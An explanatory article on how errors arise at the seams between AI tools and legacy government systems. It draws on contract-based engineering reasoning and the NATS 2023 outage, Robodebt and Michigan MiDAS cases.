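# How AI failures arise where new systems connect to old government IT

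## Why do public bodies connect AI to old computer systems?

Governments pay pensions, collect taxes and keep police records on computer systems built up over several decades. Public bodies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, such as software that sorts incoming letters or scores benefit claims for fraud risk. An AI tool takes its input from one older system and passes its output to another, and some errors appear only where the tool connects to the older systems.

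A *legacy system* is an older computer system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change, support or replace. Even a fairly new system can qualify. *Managing the risks of legacy ICT to public service delivery* (2013), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, has four case studies, one of which covers a licensing system that was only six years old but that its owner could no longer adapt. A *component* is one separately built part of a service, such as an AI model, a database or a payment engine. An *integration seam* is any point where data or control passes from one system, team or supplier to another. A clerk who reads a figure on one screen and types it into another program is working across a seam. Seams matter because of *interaction failures*, which are harmful results that arise even though each component works as specified.

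### One benefit claim, seam by seam

A claim for a British benefit may pass through a web form, a document reader, a case system, an overnight batch file and a payment engine, and end with a letter. Audits and official records describe each step, though for different benefits and in different years. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *The pension service* (2013), which examines how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) handled state pension claims on a mainframe (a large central computer) that it had introduced in 1987.

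About 110,000 claims a year, 15% of the total, then arrived through a web form that had no connection to the mainframe. Staff printed each online claim, then scanned it and typed it in as they did with paper claims. Pension centre staff could not see the online application and could not help a claimant who rang up about it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) described a similar arrangement for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, in which people apply online and case workers re-enter the information into several separate legacy systems.

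*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a Department for Work and Pensions transparency record from November 2025, describes software that reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day, mostly post that is not on the department's own forms. An existing integration layer, which carries data between the department's systems, sends the scanned images to a platform on Amazon's cloud. Programs there convert handwriting and print into text and remove personal details. An AI model then checks the text for signs that the writer may be in danger or hardship. Letters with these signs go into a daily report for trained staff, and the rest receive one of nine subject labels, such as "change of address". The report lists document numbers but no names, so staff use the numbers to find the claimants in a different system.

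That makes at least three connections around one model: mail unit to platform, platform to staff, and document number to claimant record. According to the published description, a letter that reports both severe hardship and a new address goes into the daily report and never receives an address label. The department kept its ordinary handling of post alongside the tool, and that older process has to pick up the new address. The tool plays no part in decisions on entitlement.

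Case workers open the claim itself in a case system. For state pensions this was Customer Account Management, an off-the-shelf product that DWP laid over the mainframe in 2005. It gathered data about a person from three DWP systems and the tax authority's records. Each of those four links is a seam, and staff had to make many checks that the systems agreed. The staff whom the auditors visited took the mainframe's version as correct, which made it the *system of record*, the system whose data an organisation treats as the official version.

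It also worked in batches. A batch program collects cases and processes them together at set times, often overnight, whereas a modern website responds to each request at once. Batch processing was once standard. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Efforts to Modernize EDD's Benefit Systems* (2026), a briefing for California's legislature, traces the state's benefit databases to the 1970s and 1980s, when offices ran paper applications through the computer at night. Where a file carries the day's changes from one system into another's batch, the two systems can hold different versions of the same claim until the batch runs.

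The payment engine works out the award and issues the money. In the pension service the same mainframe did this, paying 12.8 million people £1.6 billion a week. It also sent information to the system for means-tested benefits, because a change in someone's pension can affect what else they may claim. Staff worked out certain deferred pensions on spreadsheets instead.

The last step is sending the letter, which goes to whatever address the record holds. The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) child maintenance service gets about 5,000 undeliverable letters back each month. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* describes image-recognition software, built in 2021, that reads the address and reference number on each returned letter and sends them to the team. The process therefore ends with a connection back to the records. The department's risk assessment notes that the software may extract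 a wrong address. Staff review any letter from which it can extract nothing, but a plausible wrong address is harder to notice.

### How much government computing is old

The *State of digital government review* estimated that legacy systems made up 28% of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26% in 2023, and MPs repeated the figure in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The official definition covers products that have reached the end of their life or lost their supplier's support, and systems that nobody can update or that cost too much or carry too much risk. Most private companies would count more systems as legacy. The 28% figure is a rough average of survey answers that ranged from 10% to 60%, and around 15% of all respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate. The trend is also unclear, because the review's main text reports a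 26% increase in legacy systems in a year, which fits a two-point rise in their share only if departments also counted about a sixth more systems overall.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) gives a newer estimate, that legacy systems make up around one-third of the government's technology estate and almost half of its cost. Outsiders cannot check this against a list of the systems. The technology department gave the committee a dataset of legacy systems in February 2026 but asked it to keep the data confidential on security grounds, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of the correspondence. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*, a press account of outside research, reports that nearly a quarter of 319 assessed central government systems have the highest risk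 rating. Officials had planned to collect fuller data by June 2026 but later moved the date to the autumn, according to the government's roadmap page *Understanding our digital systems*.

The count for South Australia is firmer because auditors asked agencies for lists of their systems and applied written criteria to the applications on them. The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) classed 195 of 812 applications across nine agencies, or 24%, as legacy. Of these, 148 were key business applications, and at three agencies every key application was legacy. Some lists were incomplete, so the true total may differ.

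The oldest examples in the United States include state benefit systems. Vermont's unemployment mainframe dates to 1970, according to the Vermont Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization Project Update* (2025). Vermont planned to switch to a new system in spring or summer 2026.

### Why the old systems stay

The reason agencies give most readily is a lack of money to replace their old systems. Fourteen of the 18 South Australian agencies in the auditors' survey had only partial funding or none for replacement, and ten of them estimated the total cost at A$435 million. In Britain, 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still lacked funding for repair or replacement in early 2025. Half the respondents to the British government's survey said budgets for this work frequently go to something else. The vehicle licensing agency, for instance, moved funds to meet new policy on electric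 vehicles.

Keeping an old system can be expensive. The *State of digital government review* found that maintenance often costs three to four times as much as for a modern equivalent, citing the tax authority's contracts for systems in COBOL, a programming language that became standard in government in the 1970s. But the pension mainframe cost £8.9 million in 2011-12, 2.3% of the cost of the service, so a finance director would save little by replacing it. Much of the expense of old systems is staff time spent working around them, which is not part of the computer budget. At the tax authority in 2013, manual handling of exceptions made up 20% of the cost of VAT processing.

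The knowledge inside an old system is also hard to move to a new one. Its code holds decades of entitlement rules, and the people who wrote it retire. The Office of Fair Trading stayed with the original developer of its licensing system because it doubted that anyone else could support such complex and incompletely documented software. DWP had documented its pension mainframe well, but COBOL skills were declining in the department and among its suppliers. Staff who used the mainframe directly had no current training manual and worked from their own notes. However, GPA's *[US] HHS's legacy COBOL payroll system replaced* (2026), a trade body's notice, reports that the US health department moved its payroll to a cloud platform despite limited documentation and decades-old business logic.

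Another reason is that the payments cannot stop. DWP paid out £311.2 billion in benefits and State Pension in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Its pension mainframe had met its availability target in 23 of the 24 months auditors examined in 2013, and a replacement would have had to take over the records of every pensioner and everyone of working age who would one day claim. Replacing one system at a time would also have been difficult, because the department ran 11 linked mainframe systems for different benefits and modernising any one meant changing them all. Even minor changes to the pension system took around 18 months.

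Hawaii's officials give the same reason for keeping the mainframe that issues child support and state payroll. In the Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *ETS Mainframe Modernization Madness*, they warn that switching it off suddenly would disrupt services, and they aim to stop using it by June 2030. DWP has begun its upgrades with small benefits. The roadmap page *Upgrading outdated legacy systems* schedules its rebuilt Severe Disablement Allowance service for December 2026.

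### Why AI goes on top

Public bodies that waited to replace their old systems before adding AI would wait a long time. California began its first attempt at a single modern benefits system in 2016, and has moved the completion date for its new system from 2029 to 2031. Public bodies were also adding layers to old systems long before AI. In the early 2010s, the British government told a parliamentary committee that it preferred to extend the lives of such systems with "wrappers", software that sits on top and links them to newer programs. One wrapper, Customer Account Management, reduced a new state pension claim from a process of six to eight weeks to a phone call of 15 to 20 minutes.

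The National Audit Office concluded in 2013 that adding interfaces to old systems was unlikely to be enough for fully digital services. In California, the Legislative Analyst's Office found that each new function was tied to the mainframe through "informal and untested data bridges" and custom-built interfaces, none of them stress-tested since the pandemic additions. These functions were ordinary online features such as identity checks and document upload. The briefing does not describe them as AI, but an AI tool would need the same kind of bridge.

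AI is well suited to being added to old systems because they create so much reading, sorting and copying. Child protection staff in South Australia enter data twice and keep supplementary systems beside a case system from 2009. Copying also causes errors. Computer Weekly reported on a 2021 audit that put pension underpayments at £1.053 billion. No AI was involved, and the causes the auditors named included complex rules and staff copying claim details by hand between systems. The work also takes time. Investigating one returned child maintenance letter used to take about 20 minutes, so 5,000 letters a month could take nearly 1,700 hours. An AI tool that reads documents can do some of that work without any change to the mainframe.

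The old systems still limit what the new tools can do. In a survey that the National Audit Office published in March 2024, 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it, while 62% named access to good data as a barrier. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee have warned that legacy systems put AI adoption at risk. They also noted in December 2025 that departments were experimenting with AI anyway, and that AI might help to connect scattered data, which makes old systems a reason to buy AI as well.

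Public bodies connect four kinds of technology to their old computer systems. Rule-based automation applies conditions that people have written out in full, as a payment engine does when it turns years of contributions into a weekly rate. A predictive model uses past cases to estimate how likely something is. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes one that DWP has used since May 2022 to score requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to a caseworker. A language model learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and then classifies or produces text, like the model that sorts DWP's post. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through other software, rather than only producing text or scores.

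These AI systems differ in what they pass on. The fraud model sends a score to a person, who looks at the claim before anything happens to it. The letter reader sends a label or a document number. An agent with permission to edit claimant records could write a new address directly into the system of record, and the next batch run would use it.

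## How can every part pass its tests and the whole still fail?

*Component-level evaluation* means testing one part of a service, such as an AI model, apart from the systems around it. The tester has to supply the part's inputs, so the result holds only for inputs of that kind. Engineers who check computer hardware and software have long had a precise way to describe what such a test does not establish.

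### Assumptions and guarantees

The method, assume-guarantee reasoning, gives each component a contract made of two statements. The assumption, A, is what the component needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee, G, is what it delivers as long as A holds. For a payment engine, A might be that every pay figure covers one calendar month, and G that every award follows the benefit rules.

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) gives the standard condition for meeting a contract. If M stands for everything the component can do, the component satisfies the contract when

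M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Here ∩ selects the behaviour that can occur while A holds, and ⊆ requires all of it to fall within G. The condition places no limit on what happens when A is false. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) gives an equivalent definition, in which a state satisfies the contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee holds in that state. A payment engine that assumes monthly pay figures therefore still satisfies its contract if it turns weekly figures into nonsense. A tester who enters 10,000 monthly figures and gets a correct award each time has good evidence that G holds when A does, but no evidence about how the engine handles weekly figures.

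The gap matters most when one component feeds another. Suppose the first has assumption A1 and guarantee G1, and the second has A2 and G2. Testing them separately can show that A1 leads to G1 and that A2 leads to G2. To get from A1 to G2, someone also has to show that G1 leads to A2, meaning that the first component delivers what the second one needs. Neither component's own tests cover this step. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) makes it explicit by linking each assumption to the neighbouring component or parent system that has to make it true. Public bodies can do something similar with an *interface contract*, a written, checkable statement of what one system sends and what the other may assume about it.

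Two systems can be formally compatible and still fail for some people. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines components as incompatible only if every possible environment violates at least one of their assumptions. Two systems that work together for claimants on monthly pay but fail for everyone else would therefore count as compatible. Anyone checking a connection in a benefit service has to ask whether it works for the actual range of claimants, not just whether it can work.

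### One hundred thousand payslips

In an invented example, an AI reader extracts pay from 100,000 payslips, one for each claimant, and gets 99% of the amounts right. It passes the amounts to an old case system that has no code for four-weekly pay. The 8% of claimants who are paid every four weeks, 8,000 people, have their wages recorded as monthly. The case system handles everyone else correctly.

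A person on four-weekly pay receives 13 payments a year, but the case system counts 12. Someone paid £1,600 every four weeks earns £20,800 a year, and the record shows £19,200. The record understates income by 1/13, or 7.7%, whatever the person earns.

If the reader's mistakes are independent of how often people get paid, the probability that a case comes out right is 0.99 × 0.92 = 0.9108, so 8.92% of cases come out wrong.

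| | Reader gets the amount right | Reader gets the amount wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay stored correctly | 91,080 | 920 | 92,000 |
| Four-weekly pay stored as monthly | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Only the 91,080 cases in the first cell have the right annual income. The reader still scores 99%, because the score compares each amount with the payslip and the amounts on four-weekly payslips are correct. The case system would also pass its own test, since it multiplies monthly pay by 12 as its specification requires. The 99% score is a guarantee that holds with a certain probability and, like any guarantee, depends on its assumption. The 2017 paper on stochastic contracts deals with guarantees of this kind.

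A more accurate model would hardly help. At 99.9% accuracy, 8.09% of cases would still be wrong, and even a model that never misread a payslip would leave 8% wrong. Adding a four-weekly code to the case system would cut the share to 1% with the current model. Whether the two errors are independent makes little difference to the current share, which would be 8% if every misread payslip belonged to someone on four-weekly pay and 9% if none did.

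The two sources of error also do different harm, because a reader's mistakes may go in either direction, while every four-weekly claimant's income comes out too low. In a means-tested benefit, understated income leads to awards that are too high, and the department may later ask claimants to repay the money.

### Why old systems rarely have a written assumption

Someone could prevent the payslip error by reading what the case system assumes about pay before connecting anything to it, but many legacy systems have no document that lists such assumptions. One likely reason is that staff used to make the assumptions true themselves. A clerk typing in a four-weekly wage could convert it to a monthly figure first, so nobody needed to write that step into the program's specification. An AI reader that takes over the typing will not convert the figure unless someone thinks to ask for it. Private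 notes like those of the pension mainframe's staff may be the only record of such habits.

Where documents do exist, they may be too vague to build from. NATS, the company that runs Britain's en-route air traffic control, replaced its software for translating flight plans in 2018. The old version had been in place since 2004 and had grown more complex. The project team judged that the old version's documentation of route translation was not specific enough for the new system, so NATS wrote an additional guide, but its detailed steps never fully became formal requirements.

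The number of connections is another obstacle. NATS has around 270 systems, and its investigators wrote that constant changes made an up-to-date map of them all "effectively impossible". They classed this as a minor finding, but an independent panel that later examined the company called it a major one.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. *Engineering a Safer World*, by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens its argument with the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a sign of touchdown, because its engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed. It shut down the descent engines too early, and the spacecraft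 crashed. In the language of contracts, the software relied on the assumption that a signal from the legs meant the craft had landed, which was false for a short time during every descent.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which some part stops doing its job. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so neither failed. Even if a wrong requirement counts as a failure, testing the software against its requirements cannot reveal it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that most losses involving software come from requirements errors, including unhandled conditions and wrong assumptions about the surrounding system.

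Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands based on a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. Accidents can happen when this model doesn't match reality, for instance because feedback is missing, late or wrong. A program's process model may be just a few stored variables. In the payslip example, it is the field that records how often a person gets paid, and the payment engine calculates correctly from a false entry in that field.

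An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 shows how an assumption can become false after someone has checked it. Tests had originally shown that the catalyst in the plant's reactors did not react with a chemical called ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. When operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene during a restart, the two reacted and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed to keep liquid out of the flare, the plant's exhaust gas system, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until a reactor exploded. According to Leveson, the safety features worked as designed until the explosion.

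Case studies like these show that interaction accidents happen, but not how common they are. Leveson also cites a comparison of hazard analysis methods at a fertiliser plant. Experienced analysts used HAZOP, a standard method in which a team looks for possible deviations such as "no flow", and recommended 436 actions. They still missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running. This is only one plant, but the example is useful because the analysts were skilled and did not know about the fire.

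### Hidden dependencies in machine learning

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described a version of this problem for machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They drew on several years of running live models, not on an experiment, and estimated that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. A test of the model alone would then cover only a small part of what can go wrong.

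Unrecorded connections were a major concern for Sculley and colleagues. A team may write a model's predictions to a shared file, and other teams may start using the file without telling anyone. The paper calls these users undeclared consumers. If the first team then changes its model, even for the better, it changes the input of systems it doesn't know about. Unannounced changes can also affect the model's own inputs. If an input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably adjusted to the error during training, so correcting the input without telling the model's team can make the predictions worse.

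They also gave an example that would be familiar in a government office. A company replaces its product numbers but keeps the old ones in the data for a while, and a model continues to rely on them for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The deletion is sensible tidying, and no database test would fail because of it.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured what happens when someone improves one component in a chain. They studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 possible captions from the list without seeing the picture, and a third component chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the corrected output back into the chain, and asked other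 workers to rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the objects in the detector's list raised this to 69.1%, but correcting the activities, such as "holding" or "playing", lowered it to 57.1%. The language model could not always build a sensible sentence around the correct word. For example, it wrote "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer, and correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

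A fall of 0.7 percentage points is seven images in 1,000, which could be chance, but two other results make the explanation more believable. After the activity corrections, ratings for language and common sense fell while the rating for accuracy did not, as would be expected if the language model were struggling. Correcting the detector's whole list also did slightly worse, at 68.0%, than correcting only the objects. Most corrections did help, and correcting all three components brought satisfactory captions to 86.9%. The designers, who knew their system well, had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but the largest gain from correcting a single component came from the one that chose the caption.

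### The air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

On a bank holiday Monday in August 2023, NATS lost the automatic processing of flight plans for British airspace. No AI was involved. The software, FPRSA-R, was only five years old, but the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), from Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, described it as a legacy system.

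FPRSA-R connects a newer data format to an older system. Airlines file a flight plan that lists waypoints, the named points along a route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, converts the plan to a European format, adds more waypoints and sends the result to the countries concerned. The system that supplies British controllers' screens predates this format, so FPRSA-R has to find the British part of the route and translate it.

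The software's formal requirement was to work out the part of a flight's route inside British airspace from the points where the aircraft enters and leaves it. A more detailed guide written by NATS also covered waypoints that share a name, of which there are over 3,000 worldwide. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, used the guide to draw up detailed requirements, but its programmers left out the logic for handling these duplicates. With that logic, the software would have ignored any duplicate that came before the aircraft reached British airspace.

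At 08:32 a plan that was valid under international rules arrived for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. FPRSA-R found the flight's entry point into British airspace and began to look for its exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The software accepted it because the original plan also contained a DVL, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before it entered. FPRSA-R treated this as a critical error and went into maintenance mode, as its designers intended, so that no corrupt data would reach controllers.

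The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed in a separate room, but it ran the same software. It received the same flight plan, made the same match and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was there mainly for hardware faults and broken connections. Copying a part protects against wear and random breakdown, but a copy of a program contains the same mistakes. In *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), Leveson makes a related criticism of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems. Leveson thinks this is too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy Perrow considered.

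Restarting FPRSA-R did not help because a separate message switch kept sending it the same flight plan. The switch held each plan in its queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had processed it, which FPRSA-R could not do in maintenance mode. Each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again. The switch held plans so that no message got lost, and FPRSA-R shut down so that no doubtful data went any further. Both rules are sensible, but together they produced a loop. The panel found that both systems were operating as designed.

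NATS's engineers had detailed knowledge of each system, but the manufacturer understood the connection between them better. More than four hours passed before NATS called the manufacturer. The manufacturer estimated that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. Meanwhile, staff were entering flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. Air traffic managers limited flights, at the worst point to 30 an hour across British airspace, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Around 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 were delayed by over three hours, and at least 300,000 were delayed for less time. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. No safety incidents were reported as a direct result.

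The loop that prolonged the outage fits Leveson's definition of an interaction accident, but the first shutdown does not, because the manufacturer had left out something that the design called for. When a NATS engineer ran the original 2018 software on the same flight plan in June 2024, it sent the plan to staff for manual handling and kept running. That version had a separate check for nonsensical routes, which NATS had not known about. The manufacturer lost the check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021.

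NATS tested the 2021 version on more than 400,000 flight plans, including some with duplicate waypoints, and all were either processed or correctly sent to manual handling. The software had also processed about 15 million real plans since 2018. The failure required six conditions at once, including a duplicate on each side of British airspace and an exit point missing from the original plan. If such a plan turns up about once in 15 million, which is a rough guess from one event, a test of 400,000 similar plans has less than a 3% chance of containing one.

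NATS concluded that nobody could foresee and test every combination. The panel still would have expected the manufacturer and NATS to check that the code did what the written design required, which would not have depended on encountering this particular flight by chance. The panel also thought the system should have been able to set aside a flight plan it could not process and continue with the others.

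## What goes wrong when one system misreads another's data?

The flight plan that stopped NATS's software arrived undamaged, but the software interpreted DVL, the airline's code for Devil's Lake, as Deauville. Data can pass between systems unchanged and still be wrong if the receiving system gives it a different meaning. These errors are often harder to notice than missing records because the misread value looks ordinary. A program that checks incoming data can confirm that a pay field holds a plausible dollar amount, but it can't determine from the amount alone whether it covers a week or a year.

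Two systems can use different time periods, as in the payslip example, where four-weekly pay went into a monthly field. They can use the same term differently, so that a "departure" is a booking in one system and a person leaving the country in the other. The same identifier, like DVL, can refer to different things. One system's records can also be less complete than the other's, so a missing record may mean that nothing happened or that nobody wrote it down.

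All of these mismatches have led governments to accuse people of owing money or to cut off their payments. The best-documented cases come from Australia, Michigan and Britain. According to official records, the systems in all of these cases used fixed rules and data matching, not AI models.

### Annual pay read as fortnightly pay

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme that calculated and collected welfare debts. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office instead held the total that each employer had reported paying a person in a financial year.

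The welfare department had compared the two sets of records before 2015. Under Robodebt, an automated system compared them and required people to explain any discrepancy online, according to Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, which draws on the report of the royal commission that investigated the scheme. If someone did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review, according to the commission's account as reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). People could therefore be harmed by confirming a correct annual total.

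Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June. Australia's financial year starts in July, so the person was paid A$2,000 in each of the year's first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Spreading the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights puts A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person claimed benefit and truthfully reported no income.

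The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's income test. Take an invented benefit that pays A$550 a fortnight, ignores the first A$100 of income and falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. For a fortnightly income of y, it pays

max(0, 550 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 100)).

Someone with no income in a fortnight receives A$550, and someone with an income of A$1,000 receives A$100. Averaging therefore makes it look as if the person was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although they owe nothing.

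Suppose a second person has the same job and pay, but claims benefit from July to December, while working, and reports no income. This person was entitled to nothing and owes the full A$7,150.

| | Benefit received | Real entitlement | Real debt | Debt after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed after losing the job | A$7,150 | A$7,150 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Claimed while working and hid the pay | A$7,150 | A$0 | A$7,150 | A$5,850 |

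Averaging gives both people the same debt because its only income figure is the annual total, which is the same for both. Comparing totals would not expose the error, since 26 payments of A$1,000 add up to exactly the total the tax office holds.

The example assumes that the employer's record covers the whole year. The commission found that the system often averaged pay over the employment dates the employer had given, and that some of its rules were meant to allow for people's circumstances. With the correct dates, July to December, the first person would have no false debt. Even with correct dates, averaging can produce errors when pay varies within a job. A casual worker who claims all year and earns A$2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights is entitled to A$550 every four weeks under the invented rules. Averaging cuts that to A$200. With smaller earnings, the error can favour the claimant.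 Someone who earns A$200 and nothing in alternate fortnights is entitled to A$1,050 every four weeks, and averaging raises it to A$1,100.

Accountants Daily reported that the process had scrutinised payments to almost 900,000 people for the years 2010 to 2013. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

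According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government agreed to that settlement in 2020 and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June. The commission delivered its findings in July 2023. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, the main findings were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not calculate income as the Social Security Act requires. In the preface to the commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

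### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages and treated the result as evidence of fraud. In October 2013 it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with a US$47 million system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding against a claimant and set the penalty without any staff member examining the case.

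Five claimants later sued the suppliers and several officials. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarises their complaint, which describes a formula called income spreading. MiDAS divided a claimant's pay for a quarter equally among its weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. MiDAS flagged the difference between this figure and the claimant's report as possible misrepresentation.

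An averaged wage is weak evidence of an overpayment and no evidence of intent to deceive, which a finding of fraud requires. According to the complaint, MiDAS tried to establish intent with a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether claimants had intentionally provided false information. Claimants had ten days to respond, and MiDAS treated certain answers, or no answer, as proof of deliberate misrepresentation. It sent the questionnaires to claimants' online accounts. Because it was reviewing claims from the previous six years, some went to people who had long since stopped using those accounts. People who may never have seen the questionnaire were found to have committed fraud and faced a penalty of four times the overpayment.

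MiDAS also made decisions without information that the agency already held. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation republished by Government Technology, drew on appeal rulings and internal reports. CSG Government Solutions, the contractor managing the project, reported in May 2014 that supporting documents for cases converted from the old system were often no longer available. By September, cases from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload.

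One of the rulings concerned a landscaping worker who had accurately told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013, shortly before the switch to MiDAS. The agency had denied him benefits because he quit. MiDAS later accused him of fraud, and a judge threw out the finding in April 2014 after the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud.

MiDAS could also miss documents that arrived after the switch. Staff scanned faxes and letters into a separate system called FileNet, and CSG noted that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS. In January 2015 a judge reversed a fraud finding against a man who had faxed in his form. The form had gone into FileNet, which MiDAS could not read, so nobody processed it and MiDAS handled his case as if he had sent nothing.

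Agency officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the converted data, and the rulings do not show how many false findings it caused. The effect of averaging is better documented.

### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The state first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and overturned the finding in 20,965 of them, or 93% (Associated Press, 2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part after the computer identified them. By May 2017, it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

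Findings that involved staff had a much lower error rate, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong, and the agency's list of reasons helps to explain why. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An official who opened such a case would have seen the same misread figure the computer used, showing pay in weeks for which the claimant had reported none, so adding a person would have done little to catch the error. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% it already had the relevant information, which had arrived after the decision.

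The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gives the final count for people who had not appealed.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
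| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% covers only the first cases the state reviewed. The agency reversed about 70% of all 62,784 findings in the final count, and it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

A reversed fraud finding does not necessarily mean that the agency had paid the person correctly. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of those people may have been overpaid and others may have owed nothing, but the published figures do not separate them.

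There had been an earlier warning in the results of appeals. The state's Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, so that figure alone could not show how many of the findings that were not appealed were wrong. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes another report, from April, which found that the agency needed to gather better information before making a fraud finding and to explain its accusations more clearly.

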